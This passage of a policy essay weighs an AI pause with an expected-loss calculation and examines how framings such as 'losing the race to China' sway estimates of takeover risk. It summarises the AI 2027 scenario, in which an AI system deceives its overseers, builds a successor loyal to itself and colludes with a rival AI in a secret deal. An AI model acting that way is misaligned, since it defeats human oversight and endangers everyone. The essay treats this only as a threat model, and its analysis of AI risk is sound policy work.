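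Whether that 30% is reasonable depends on the same disputed premises as the story of Sable, and no measure of speed can settle those. AI 2027 could be right that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027 and still be wrong about the danger, if humans remain firmly in control several years later. If AI systems take over in 2040, its error about the date will matter little.

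## How one description can change both probabilities and stakes

A decision about a pause depends on the chance of takeover with and without one, the other dangers a pause would bring, and the stakes, meaning how good or bad each outcome would be. Stakes and probabilities are supposed to be independent, since rain is no more likely on a day when you would hate to get wet. But a phrase such as "losing the race to China" can make an outcome seem both more likely and worse, and people who change their minds after hearing it may not know which judgment changed.

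### The choice as a calculation

In a simple version of the choice, the two possible disasters are AI takeover and world domination by a rival power that keeps developing AI while others pause. They are defined as mutually exclusive so that no future is counted twice. A future in which a rival wins and then loses control of its AI systems counts as a takeover.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p_race and p_pause | The chance of takeover without a pause and with one |
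| L | The loss if AI systems take over |
| q_race and q_pause | The chance that a rival dominates, without a pause and with one |
| R | The loss if a rival dominates |
| D | The other costs of delay, such as medical advances that arrive later |

L, R and D can be on any scale, as long as it is the same for all three. To get the expected loss of each option, multiply the loss from each disaster by its probability and add the results, plus D for the pause:

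Racing: p_race × L + q_race × R

Pausing: p_pause × L + q_pause × R + D

A pause is better when its expected loss is smaller, which is the case when

(p_race − p_pause) × L > (q_pause − q_race) × R + D

The left side is the benefit of making takeover less likely, and the right side is the harm of making domination more likely plus the other harms of delay.

Suppose someone thinks a pause would lower the chance of takeover from 20% to 12% but raise the chance of domination from 10% to 30%. They set L at 100, R at 30 and D at 1. The left side is 8% of 100, which is 8. The right side is 20% of 30, plus 1, which is 7. The left side is larger, so this person should favour a pause. The table shows what happens if they change their mind about the rival.

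| What the person now thinks of domination | R | q_pause | Left side | Right side | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting view | 30 | 30% | 8 | 7 | Pause |
| Twice as bad | 60 | 30% | 8 | 13 | Race |
| No worse, but likelier after a pause | 30 | 50% | 8 | 13 | Race |
| Twice as bad, but less likely after a pause | 60 | 15% | 8 | 4 | Pause |

Doubling R has exactly the same effect as raising q_pause to 50%, so someone who knows only that this person has turned against a pause can't tell whether a belief or a valuation changed. The difference matters to anyone who wants to argue with them, because evidence about the rival's computer chips could correct a mistaken estimate of 50% but has no bearing on whether domination should be rated 30 or 60.

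The calculation uses the differences between the probabilities, not their size, so a pessimist who puts takeover at 60% without a pause and 52% with one also gets a left side of 8.

The starting numbers are also close enough to break-even that a small error in either p_pause or R can reverse the result. Racing comes out ahead if p_pause is just over 13% instead of 12%, or if R is just over 35 instead of 30. Nobody can estimate either number that precisely, so a description can change the result by distorting one of them slightly.

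D may itself include a probability, because a pause might never end. If there is a 5% chance of that, and never getting the benefits of advanced AI would be a loss of 60, D rises by 3. The right side is then 10, and racing is better. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace of AI Impacts makes separate claims about the stakes and the probability, and readers can accept either one without the other. She thinks the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little. She also thinks the world is unlikely to keep AI development switched off for an extremely long time, because people would hardly forget about something so valuable.

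### The pause that Christiano wants

In late 2026, slowing or pausing AI development is a real option. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist argued for slowing down AI research (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown*). In November, Mowshowitz thought companies or governments might act together to limit the pace of development or pause it.

In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview published on 16 November, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause. He had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September but was speaking as a private citizen. He described the danger of takeover as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and significantly higher if developers go full speed ahead without precautions. He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow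 down. About two months earlier, in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he had put the risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three. He wrote that these numbers roughly conveyed the size of the problem and did not come from a model.

Christiano's proposal is much narrower than a ban on AI. As Patel summarises it, AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers a system learns in training. "I think they should stop that right now," Christiano said of the work on algorithms. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano thinks fixing security would take at least several months, possibly six to twelve, and admits that few people share his view.

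Many objections to a pause assume that it helps a rival, so that q_pause is well above q_race. Christiano expects that companies will need to slow down anyway once AI systems are improving very fast. If their security is still weak by then, a rival could steal the systems or the methods and race ahead, and the companies could no longer slow down without letting the rival get ahead. On this argument, continuing now raises both p_race and q_race. Suppose a reader who sets R at 60 and q_pause at 30% becomes convinced that theft makes q_race 25% instead of 10%. The right side falls from 13 to 4, and the reader should switch from racing to pausing. This argument can persuade people who would find domination terrible, because they can accept it without fearing the rival any less.

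### When a worse outcome seems more likely

The calculation works only if people can estimate a probability without being swayed by the stakes. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, tested this with a picture of an orchard in which more than 2,000 coloured cells stood for apple trees. People estimated the chance that a farmer's daughter, picking at random, would take an apple from a bad tree. Some read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous, and others read that they were sour.

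Both groups saw the same pictures, so the correct answers were the same, but in three experiments the people who read about poison gave higher estimates. The effect was small, accounting for only about 2% of the differences between people's estimates in the largest experiment, which had more than 200 people.

Harris also tried a story about a bomber that is low on fuel and has to drop its bomb, which will land either in a river or beside it. People's estimates did not differ depending on whether the land beside the river was a crowded city or empty fields. One possible reason is that nobody in the story can control where the bomb lands, whereas the farmer can still try to keep his daughter out of the orchard. Harris and colleagues tested this by telling a new group of people that the apples were poisonous. In one version the farmer was deciding whether to put up an electric fence, and in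 the other he had run out of options. People gave higher estimates when the fence was still possible, except where nearly all the trees were bad.

The researchers explain this by the different consequences of underestimating and overestimating a risk. If a colleague has meningitis, underestimating your chance of catching it could kill you, while overestimating it would lead to some worry and a visit to the doctor. People therefore lean towards the safer error when someone could act on the estimate. On this view, people do not automatically judge a severe outcome to be more likely.

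A pause meets both conditions, because the outcomes are severe and people can still act. Someone who mainly fears takeover has a reason to round p_race up, and someone who mainly fears a rival has a reason to round q_pause up. Both would then count severity twice, since L and R already include it. The effect on the result depends on how they round. Adding 3 percentage points to both p_race and p_pause leaves the difference at 8 points, but raising each by a quarter, to 25% and 15%, widens it to 10 points and exaggerates the benefit of a pause.

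Some experiments have found the opposite, that people consider an outcome less likely when it would be bad for them. In 1965 Pruitt and Hoge had people watch two lights flash and judge how likely one of them was to flash next. People thought a flash was likelier the more money it would earn them, and less likely the more it would lose them. This looks like wishful thinking, but the participants may just have doubted that a psychologist would take their money. In 1995 Bar-Hillel and Budescu looked for wishful thinking in about 1,300 probability judgments and found it in only 30%. So we can't safely assume that frightened people overestimate the chance of takeover or that hopeful people underestimate it.

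### When people stop attending to the odds

Strong emotion can also lead people to focus on how bad an outcome would be and overlook how likely it is, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Probability Neglect* (2002).

His main evidence comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid an experiment with some chance of a $20 penalty or, in another version, of a painful but safe electric shock. For the penalty, people offered 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance as a 1% chance. For the shock, the median offer was $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%, according to Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*.

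Another experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee did not replicate. They asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When people had only a 1% chance of getting their choice, 70% chose the kiss, compared with 35% when it was certain. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated this with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 47% choosing the kiss at a 1% chance and 51% when it was certain. The shock result has more support, because Zeckhauser and Sunstein ran a revised version and found no significant difference between what people would pay to avoid a 1% chance of a shock and a certain one. Sunstein thinks large differences in probability often matter even to emotional people, though less than they should, and that people consider the odds more when they can see what a precaution costs.

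An experiment at Harvard Law School tests framing more directly because it varied both the description of a danger and its probability. Zeckhauser and Sunstein asked students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Half the students read a vivid description of the cancer as gruesome and painful. The table gives the average offers, with the number of students in brackets.

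| Risk removed | Plain description | Vivid description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 (20) | $250 (13) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 (19) | $211 (15) |

For the smaller risk, the vivid text more than tripled the average offer, although it told the students little new about cancer. The groups were too small for the exact figures to be reliable. The offers also don't directly show what changed, because they reflect both how bad the cancer seems and how likely it is. If the text had only made the cancer seem worse, offers for the larger risk should have more than tripled too. They barely rose, which suggests that the students stopped considering the odds. But the highest answer on the form was "$800 or more", so offers for the larger risk had less room to rise.

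Probability neglect can turn people against a pause that would reduce the danger they fear. Someone too frightened of takeover to distinguish a 20% risk from a 12% risk will see no benefit in the pause, and may hold out for a policy that promises to remove the danger completely. Someone equally frightened of a rival may treat 10% and 30% as the same and miss the main drawback of pausing. Sunstein allows that when nobody can assign any probabilities, people may do well to focus on the worst case. That rule doesn't settle whether to pause if takeover is the worst case, because takeover could happen with or without a pause.

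A description can change people's view of something it doesn't mention. In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues had 1,552 people rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on a ten-point scale. The participants then read about either the risks or the benefits and rated both again.

| What the texts emphasised | Average change in the other rating |
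|---|---|
| High risks | Benefits fell by 1.01 points |
| Low risks | Benefits rose by 0.74 |
| High benefits | Risks fell by 0.62 |
| Low benefits | Risks fell by 0.14 |

Reading that a technology's benefits were low didn't raise people's rating of its risks, as it should have if they relied only on a general good or bad feeling about it. Efendić and colleagues also note that they didn't show feelings caused the other changes. Still, the results suggest that a warning about takeover could also make the medical advances that a pause would delay seem less valuable. The reader would then have a higher p_race and a lower D, and both changes favour the pause.

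### Swapping the description

A person can check how a description affects their judgment by writing down all seven numbers, then doing so again with a different description that fits the same facts. For example, the full title of Patel's interview with Christiano includes the claim that we could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government. Christiano's one in three chance would equally support a title saying that such AIs are probably more than a year away. A reader whose p_race is higher after the first title than after the second has been swayed by the wording.

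Suppose the person with the starting numbers first reads about "a year-long halt to improve security" and then about "giving up the lead for a year". The second description leads them to raise both q_pause, from 30% to 40%, and R, from 30 to 40. The change in q_pause alone would raise the right side from 7 to 10, and the change in R alone would raise it to 9. Together they raise it to 13, because the calculation multiplies them. These two modest changes turn a narrow case for pausing into a clear case for racing.

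For each number that changed, the person should try to name the fact that changed it. If they can't, they have no good reason to prefer the new number to the old one, and can treat the two as the ends of a range. Here q_pause ranges from 30% to 40% and R from 30 to 40. The right side could be anywhere from 7 to 13, so the person doesn't yet know which option they prefer. If their preference changed but none of the numbers did, either the calculation leaves something out or they aren't using it.

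Researchers should ask for numerical estimates, because people interpret words such as "possible" and "unlikely" differently depending on the subject. Weber and Hilton found in 1990 that people gave such words higher percentages when the event was severe, while Fischer and Jungermann found the reverse in 1996. People also remember their first answers and may repeat them to seem consistent. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning people to separate groups, as in the proposed test of takeover stories. They should also ask some people only for probabilities and others only for losses, because people who have already picked a side may adjust one estimate to justify the other.

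The same check works for analogies. Grace compares people who fear that AI development would never restart with a person on fire who won't let her put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. Her point is about restarting, but the person in her comparison is already burning, so p_race is in effect 100%. Putting out the fire also has almost no downside, and there is no rival. A reader who finds the comparison convincing may have accepted these assumptions along with her point.

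### When a description should change the numbers

Some descriptions give people good reasons to revise their estimates. "Giving up the lead" implies that there is a lead, which a reader may not have known. Researchers can test whether this information explains the change by adding it to both descriptions as a plain sentence, such as "the rival is about four months behind". If q_pause is then the same after either description, the reader was responding to the information. If it is still higher after "giving up the lead", the wording has its own effect.

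According to Constantin, Christiano said in his interview that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of the work on algorithms. A reader who hadn't known this has a reason to raise q_race, because a capable government could presumably do at least as well.

A speaker's choice of words can also be evidence. If an intelligence official who has always spoken of a "pause" starts calling it "surrender", the official may have learned something about the rival. The same word in a campaign advert is almost no evidence, because the advertisers would have used it anyway.

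Valuations are harder to check, because no fact determines how bad domination by a rival would be. A description might remind someone that such domination could last for generations, and they might reasonably raise R without learning anything new. They should keep the higher number only if they still agree with it after reading both descriptions side by side and giving the same thought to how long an AI takeover would last.

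Learning that an outcome would be worse is sometimes a reason to think it less likely. Severe accidents are usually rarer than mild ones, partly because people work harder to prevent them. If a government learns that a takeover would be permanent, it may test AI systems more strictly, and p_race could fall as L rises. A reader should look for signs of stricter testing before lowering the estimate.

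## "Racing China": what the framing assumes and changes

American opponents of a pause often say that it would mean losing the race to China. In the story this phrase implies, China is close behind the United States in AI. If the United States pauses, China carries on, overtakes it, gains a lead that nobody can resist, and uses that lead in ways nearly as bad as an AI takeover. If the United States keeps going, it builds the most powerful systems first and stays in control of them. All of these claims must be true for the story to hold, but people who hear the phrase seldom weigh them one at a time.

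### What has to be true

The claim that China would use its lead in ways nearly as bad as takeover combines a belief about what China would do and a judgment about how bad that would be, so it has two rows in the table. The probabilities are invented, and each of the first four is conditional on the rows above it being true.

| Claim | Belief or valuation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China is close behind | Belief | 80% |
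| China would continue if the United States paused | Belief | 75% |
| China would gain a decisive lead | Belief | 50% |
| China would use the lead to dominate the world | Belief | 40% |
| Chinese domination would be nearly as bad as takeover | Valuation | None |
| The United States would keep control of what it builds first | Belief | 80% |

The first four probabilities multiply to 12%, which is the chance that China dominates the world after an American pause. The 80% in the last row doesn't belong in that product, because it describes a future without a pause. If China has a 5% chance of dominating without a pause, pausing adds 7 percentage points to that risk.

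The person in the previous section thought a pause would cut the chance of takeover from 20% to 12%. With these figures, they should favour a pause if they consider Chinese domination a third as bad as takeover. If they consider it just as bad, the benefits of a pause exactly equal its downsides, including the other downsides of delay. Much of the argument's force therefore depends on how bad they consider Chinese domination compared with takeover.

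The 12% may be too low because it leaves out other routes. A long pause could let even a distant rival catch up, and that rival need not be China.

The word "race" also doesn't specify what counts as winning. Some people mean a race to superintelligence. David Sacks, when he was the White House's AI adviser, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy news site Transformer. The stack is the chips, models and software that other countries build on. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Colin Kahl, a former US defence official, discussed the danger of China dominating it. The United States would lose money and influence if its companies lost customers to Chinese ones, but that is a much smaller loss than conquest. Listeners can easily mistake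 good evidence about the commercial contest for evidence about the military one.

People have also used the same phrase to support opposite policies. According to Transformer, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips to win the race. Sacks preferred that Chinese AI systems run on American chips, so that China would have less reason to make its own.

### The case for staying ahead

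Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the fullest cases for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to take over AI research and compress decades of military progress into a few years. He thought a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive as the technological advantage in the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with far more advanced weapons defeated Iraq within weeks and lost few soldiers. He also thought a dictatorship with such a lead might last indefinitely, since it would no longer depend on the loyalty of human soldiers and police.

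His case is stronger than most because he also took the danger of losing control seriously. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the United States could use part of its lead for safety work at the critical moment and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. On this view, racing now gives the United States the chance to slow down later, and a country that pauses too early will have no lead to use.

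In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and asked whether Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese AI if the United States paused and China did not. He had read AI 2027 and didn't reject a pause outright, but he was unsure whether China would pause too, which reliable inspections could in principle answer. By saying "enslaved", though, he made the possible harm sound more severe without giving any reason to think it likely.

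Versions of this view are common among American leaders. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic think a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Republican and a Democratic senator at a May 2025 hearing, both of whom wanted to beat China.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find several hidden assumptions in Aschenbrenner's plan. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war to prevent it. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting a safety regime, or disarm it without unacceptable harm. American leaders would also have to want such a regime, but the current administration has shown little concern about whether a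 superintelligence would be aligned. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator at home.

The prospect of war is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument. He thinks a lead of a year or two would be decisive, but the more decisive it would be, the more reason China has to attack before the United States gets one.

### How close China is

Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on a large lead. He argued that a lead of a year or two would leave time for safety work, but that a month or two would not.

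Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far models whose weights anyone can download, including the best Chinese ones, lag behind closed models. For each open-weight model, he found when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the best publicly available model had since reached 368.

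The 93-day lag depends partly on when Raschka made the comparison, since it grows by a day each day until China releases a better model. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. But Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that customers could already use the model over the internet on 23 October, so Moonshot, its Chinese developer, had matched Fable 5.1's level within 52 days of Fable 5.1's release. On another index that Willison cites, only one model scored higher than Kimi at the time.

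Other measures show a wider gap. Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests. It put the lag at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably more reliable. That analysis predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, however.

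None of these figures measures the gap between unreleased models, which matters most in a race to superintelligence. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The private gap is the public gap plus the time the American company held its finished model before release, minus the time the Chinese company held its own. If Anthropic had finished Fable 5.1 four months before releasing it and Moonshot had finished Kimi one month before, the gap of 52 days would become almost five months. If Moonshot had waited longer than Anthropic, the gap would shrink, or China might even be ahead.

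Test scores also don't show who could build the next, much larger system. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. A follower can also keep pace partly by copying the leader, so it might slow down if the leader paused and published nothing new. A three-month gap could then take much longer than three months to close.

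The public evidence fits what Vance said on The Glenn Beck Program, that the United States was ahead but nobody who claimed it was far ahead should be believed. But in a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), three times as many Americans said that China was more advanced in AI as said that the United States was, though many were unsure. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that the claim that China will surely catch up spreads widely because it is a simple story.

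The first claim in the table therefore seems broadly true, at least for public models. A small gap makes a long pause by the United States alone riskier, but it also leaves little lead to use for safety. Someone who creates urgency by saying that China is three months behind can't also promise a year of careful safety work before the race ends.

### What China would do during a pause

Transformer summarises the evidence on China's intentions. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for AI, aims to spread AI through the economy and mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 commits China only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not pooled the country's computing power, as a serious state programme would require, and its main economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity. But the heads of several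 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote a paper on how technology companies have used the idea of a race. In an earlier work, which Rendall and colleagues quote, he concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a passage that describes the real race to AGI as mainly between American companies.

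Many people who promote the story benefit from it. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official concluded this was a sales pitch. Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres.

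These interests are a good reason to check the claims, but they don't make them false. The critics aren't neutral either. Transformer discloses that its main funder is a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The critics also cite one another and write together, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

The evidence that China isn't racing should lower a reader's estimate for the fourth row of the table, and perhaps the third, more than their estimate that China would continue through an American pause. A government that sees AI as a technology like electricity is less likely to be planning to dominate the world with it, but it also has less reason to stop. Leaders who see AI mainly as a cure for slow growth and an ageing population may find an American pause puzzling and carry on building.

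There is little direct evidence that China would coordinate. Transformer cites a 2026 Wall Street Journal report that the two governments were considering official talks about AI, led on the American side by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Two Chinese scientists also joined Senator Bernie Sanders on Capitol Hill to discuss cooperation on AI rules. Neither shows that Beijing would accept a pause. Rendall and colleagues see more hope for joint safety research, because no country wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence. For much the same reason, the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

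What the United States says may affect whether China would agree to pause. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the American government published a plan whose opening line announced a race for global dominance in AI. One Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is a single remark, but it illustrates how talk of a race could make China less willing to pause, and so make the race argument truer.

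Katja Grace's 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* argues that people give up on coordination too quickly, given how often societies have held back valuable technologies. In the 1970s, for example, biologists agreed to stop some experiments that combined the genes of different species until they had worked out safety rules. But that agreement involved a fairly small community of scientists and no obvious military advantage, so it is only modest evidence about whether two rival powers could coordinate.

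The race argument is an objection to one country pausing alone. If each country pauses only while inspectors can confirm that the other has paused too, China's willingness to continue matters much less, and the main question becomes whether inspections would work.

### A race that nobody controls

People who warn of Chinese domination usually assume that China would keep control of its own AI. If it didn't, the AI would take over, and it would matter little which country had been ahead. The argument for racing therefore depends on China being able to control AI well enough to use it as a weapon, and on haste not making American systems much harder to control.

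Grace argues in *Time* that an arms race is the wrong picture for AI. She compares it instead to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by walking carefully, but someone may sprint for fear that another person will. Each person in the crowd is safer going slowly even if someone else runs, because an extra runner makes the ice more likely to break under everyone.

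Whether that is true of AI depends on the numbers. Suppose that a country in a hurry has a 50% chance of keeping control of its superintelligence, and a country that takes its time has an 80% chance. A takeover is a loss of 100, Chinese domination is a loss of 30, and an American victory is no loss at all. If the United States hurries and wins, the expected loss is 50. If it lets an unhurried China win, the expected loss is 20 from the risk of takeover plus 24 from the risk of domination, or 44 in total. A person with these views should prefer to lose a slow race than to win a fast one. If they rated domination above 37.5, they should prefer to hurry. (The example also assumes that China would slow down once nobody was pressing it, which is uncertain.)

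The physicist Max Tegmark calls the contest a "suicide race". He wrote in 2024 that, unlike an arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser, a suicide race is one both sides lose if either crosses the finish line. This phrase is as loaded as "losing the race to China". It implies that the chance of keeping control is close to zero. If that were true, no fear of China could justify racing. Someone who puts the risk of takeover at 20% doesn't believe that, but the phrase may still make them more opposed to racing. "Suicide" also suggests that everyone dies, although humans could survive a takeover.

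Evidence could do more to settle the dispute about whether a lead would be decisive. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find a rival's nuclear submarines or stop its missiles, leaving the rival defenceless. Rendall and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts even by a superintelligence, and others who expect spies to erase any lead quickly. If the sceptics are right, an American pause and a Chinese lead are both less dangerous than supporters of the race argument claim. But governments could still go to war over a lead they wrongly believed to be decisive.

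### Two endings and a treaty

The choice between AI 2027's two endings depends on a Chinese rival. In October 2027, a leaked memo warns that OpenBrain's best system, Agent-4, is probably misaligned. A committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to keep using it while the Chinese company DeepCent is only about two months behind. The people in charge fear that they will "catastrophically lose to China", a phrase quoted in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a critical essay from Perry World House.

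In the "race" ending, the committee keeps Agent-4, which builds a successor loyal to itself. The successor and its Chinese counterpart later arrange a peace deal and design a new system to enforce it. Both governments trust this system, but it serves neither. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee isolates Agent-4, finds that it has been deceiving them, and replaces it with systems that people can understand better. The United States stays ahead because the president gives OpenBrain the computing power of other American companies. China's system, which is also misaligned, betrays its government in a secret deal with the American system, and a small group of Americans ends up with enormous power.

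Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, then added a more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises. The race argument warns that the Chinese government could dominate the world with an AI that obeys it, but this happens in neither ending. In the race ending, fear of that outcome leads to the takeover. The two stories show how easily an author can build in a view about control, but they can't show that Chinese domination is unlikely. They also leave out some options, since the slowdown works only because the United States finds another way to stay ahead.

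Stories about an AI race may also help cause one. A guest on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* made this charge against both *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* in the episode "Nathan Goes to China #3". The charge is plausible in principle, because a government that expects its rival to race has a reason to race too. Nobody seems to have measured whether these texts changed any government's expectations.

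AI 2040, the same team's later scenario, has the United States and China agree to what Axios reports as a "verified slowdown". Companies in several countries would keep improving their systems, but slowly. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, says development would take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. In the scenario, the economy still roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans are in paid work. The objection that a pause would delay every benefit of AI therefore does not apply to this slowdown.

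The treaty story also depends on five things all happening. Both governments must want the deal. Inspectors must be able to find hidden data centres. Neither side must get around the limits with more efficient algorithms, which Rendall and colleagues expect to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run. The deal must survive changes of leadership until 2040, and researchers must use the time to learn how to align a superintelligence. If each of these has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a 33% chance. A deal with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has only about an even chance of surviving for 13 years.

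This doesn't make the treaty a bad idea. A deal that collapsed in 2035 would still have given researchers several extra years, though Kokotajlo's team worries that the race afterwards could be faster. The treaty story should be compared with the race story, which most people never have to write out. For racing to work, the United States has to win, keep control, and avoid a war on the way.

### What surveys and experiments have found

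Several polls have asked Americans to weigh AI safety against competition with China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that in April 2026 most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes another poll, which found safeguards more popular than being ahead of China in technology. A coalition of artists' organisations that campaigns on AI and copyright commissioned that poll.

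Change Research found a clear difference between the parties, while the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) calls partisan differences negligible. The institute worded several questions in more than one way, paired most policies with the strongest objection to them, and found that support for oversight persisted across the wordings.

Americans' views on how important it is for the United States to lead the world in AI also appear to differ from poll to poll. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* used a scale from 0 to 10. The Pew Research Center asked people to choose a description, and 43% said U.S. leadership was extremely or very important, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats.

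These results don't show that the race framing is weak. Voters could accept that "China might take the lead" and still dread that "China will rule the world", which would be a much greater loss. No published study seems to have described the same pause in each way to a different randomly chosen group, then asked both groups how likely and how bad Chinese domination would be.

An older experiment, reported in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (part of a 2019 report on American attitudes to AI), came fairly close. Researchers randomly gave people different messages about an AI arms race, such as one stressing China's ambitions and another stressing the dangers of the race itself. Participants then rated two policies: investing more in military AI to avoid falling behind, and cooperating with China even if the US lost some advantages. People tended to agree with both, apparently without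 noticing the conflict. The messages made little difference, except that reading about the dangers of an arms race reduced support for military investment. The questions were about weapons, not a pause, and public opinion of AI may have changed in the seven years since.

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a small pilot study that tested a much more vivid story. Its 42 participants came from a chat group of LessWrong, an online forum where many members worry about AI risk. About half of them first had to imagine being president of the United States. In the story, a Chinese AI system has begun to improve itself rapidly, and China will hand it control of its military within days or weeks. The president's advisers unanimously recommend an immediate strike with everything available. After deciding whether to authorise the strike, these participants estimated how likely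 four kinds of cooperation were within 100 years. The others made the same estimates without reading the story.

| Cooperation between the United States and China | Without the story | With the story |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI labs and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust pause in AI development by both countries | 13% | 19% |
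| A joint project that takes over most AI research | 13% | 20% |

All four estimates were 5 to 9 percentage points higher after the story. A combined test gave a p-value of 0.04, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 25 such studies. But the same people answered all four questions, and someone who is hopeful about inspections is probably hopeful about treaties too, so the four differences are closer to one result than to four. The story may have led people to think that a frightening crisis would push the two countries to cooperate, as some crises did in the Cold War. Everyone who read the story also had to make the decision before giving their estimates, so they may have been reacting to that as well.

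Of those who read the story, 38% (about eight people) authorised the strike. The story had presented most of the race argument's beliefs as facts or as the firm view of the readers' advisers: China was ahead, would not stop, was hiding its intentions and might soon threaten the country's existence. It also offered no way to talk to Beijing. People who did not read the story did not answer the question about the strike, so the study can't show how many would have attacked after a calmer account of the same events.

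## "Russian roulette" and "risky surgery": two pictures of the same gamble

Supporters of a pause say that AI companies are playing Russian roulette, a game in which a player spins the cylinder of a six-chamber revolver loaded with one bullet and fires at their own head. This comparison makes carrying on sound dangerous, just as talk of losing to China makes a pause sound dangerous. In 2026 the philosopher Nick Bostrom replied that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal illness. Two people who agree on the size of the danger can still disagree about what to do because each finds a different comparison obviously right.

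### Counting the bullets

Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023), a public policy lawyer and a computer scientist, compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette in their Nautilus magazine essay *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*. They argue that nobody can control a superintelligence, because doing so would require explaining and predicting the choices of something far more intelligent than any human. They think even the safest AI we can hope for would amount to roulette "with a live round in almost every chamber". They call for an immediate pause and write that there is no hurry to develop superintelligence.

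Stuart Russell uses the comparison mainly to object to who is taking the risk. In April 2024, according to ITU's *Moving AI governance from principles to practice*, he called it unacceptable that private companies play "Russian roulette with the entire human race for private gain". *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that he told a news agency in New Delhi in February 2026 that governments that allow this are guilty of a "total dereliction of duty". Russell also said he believes the heads of the main AI companies all want to stop racing, but that investors would replace any who stopped alone.

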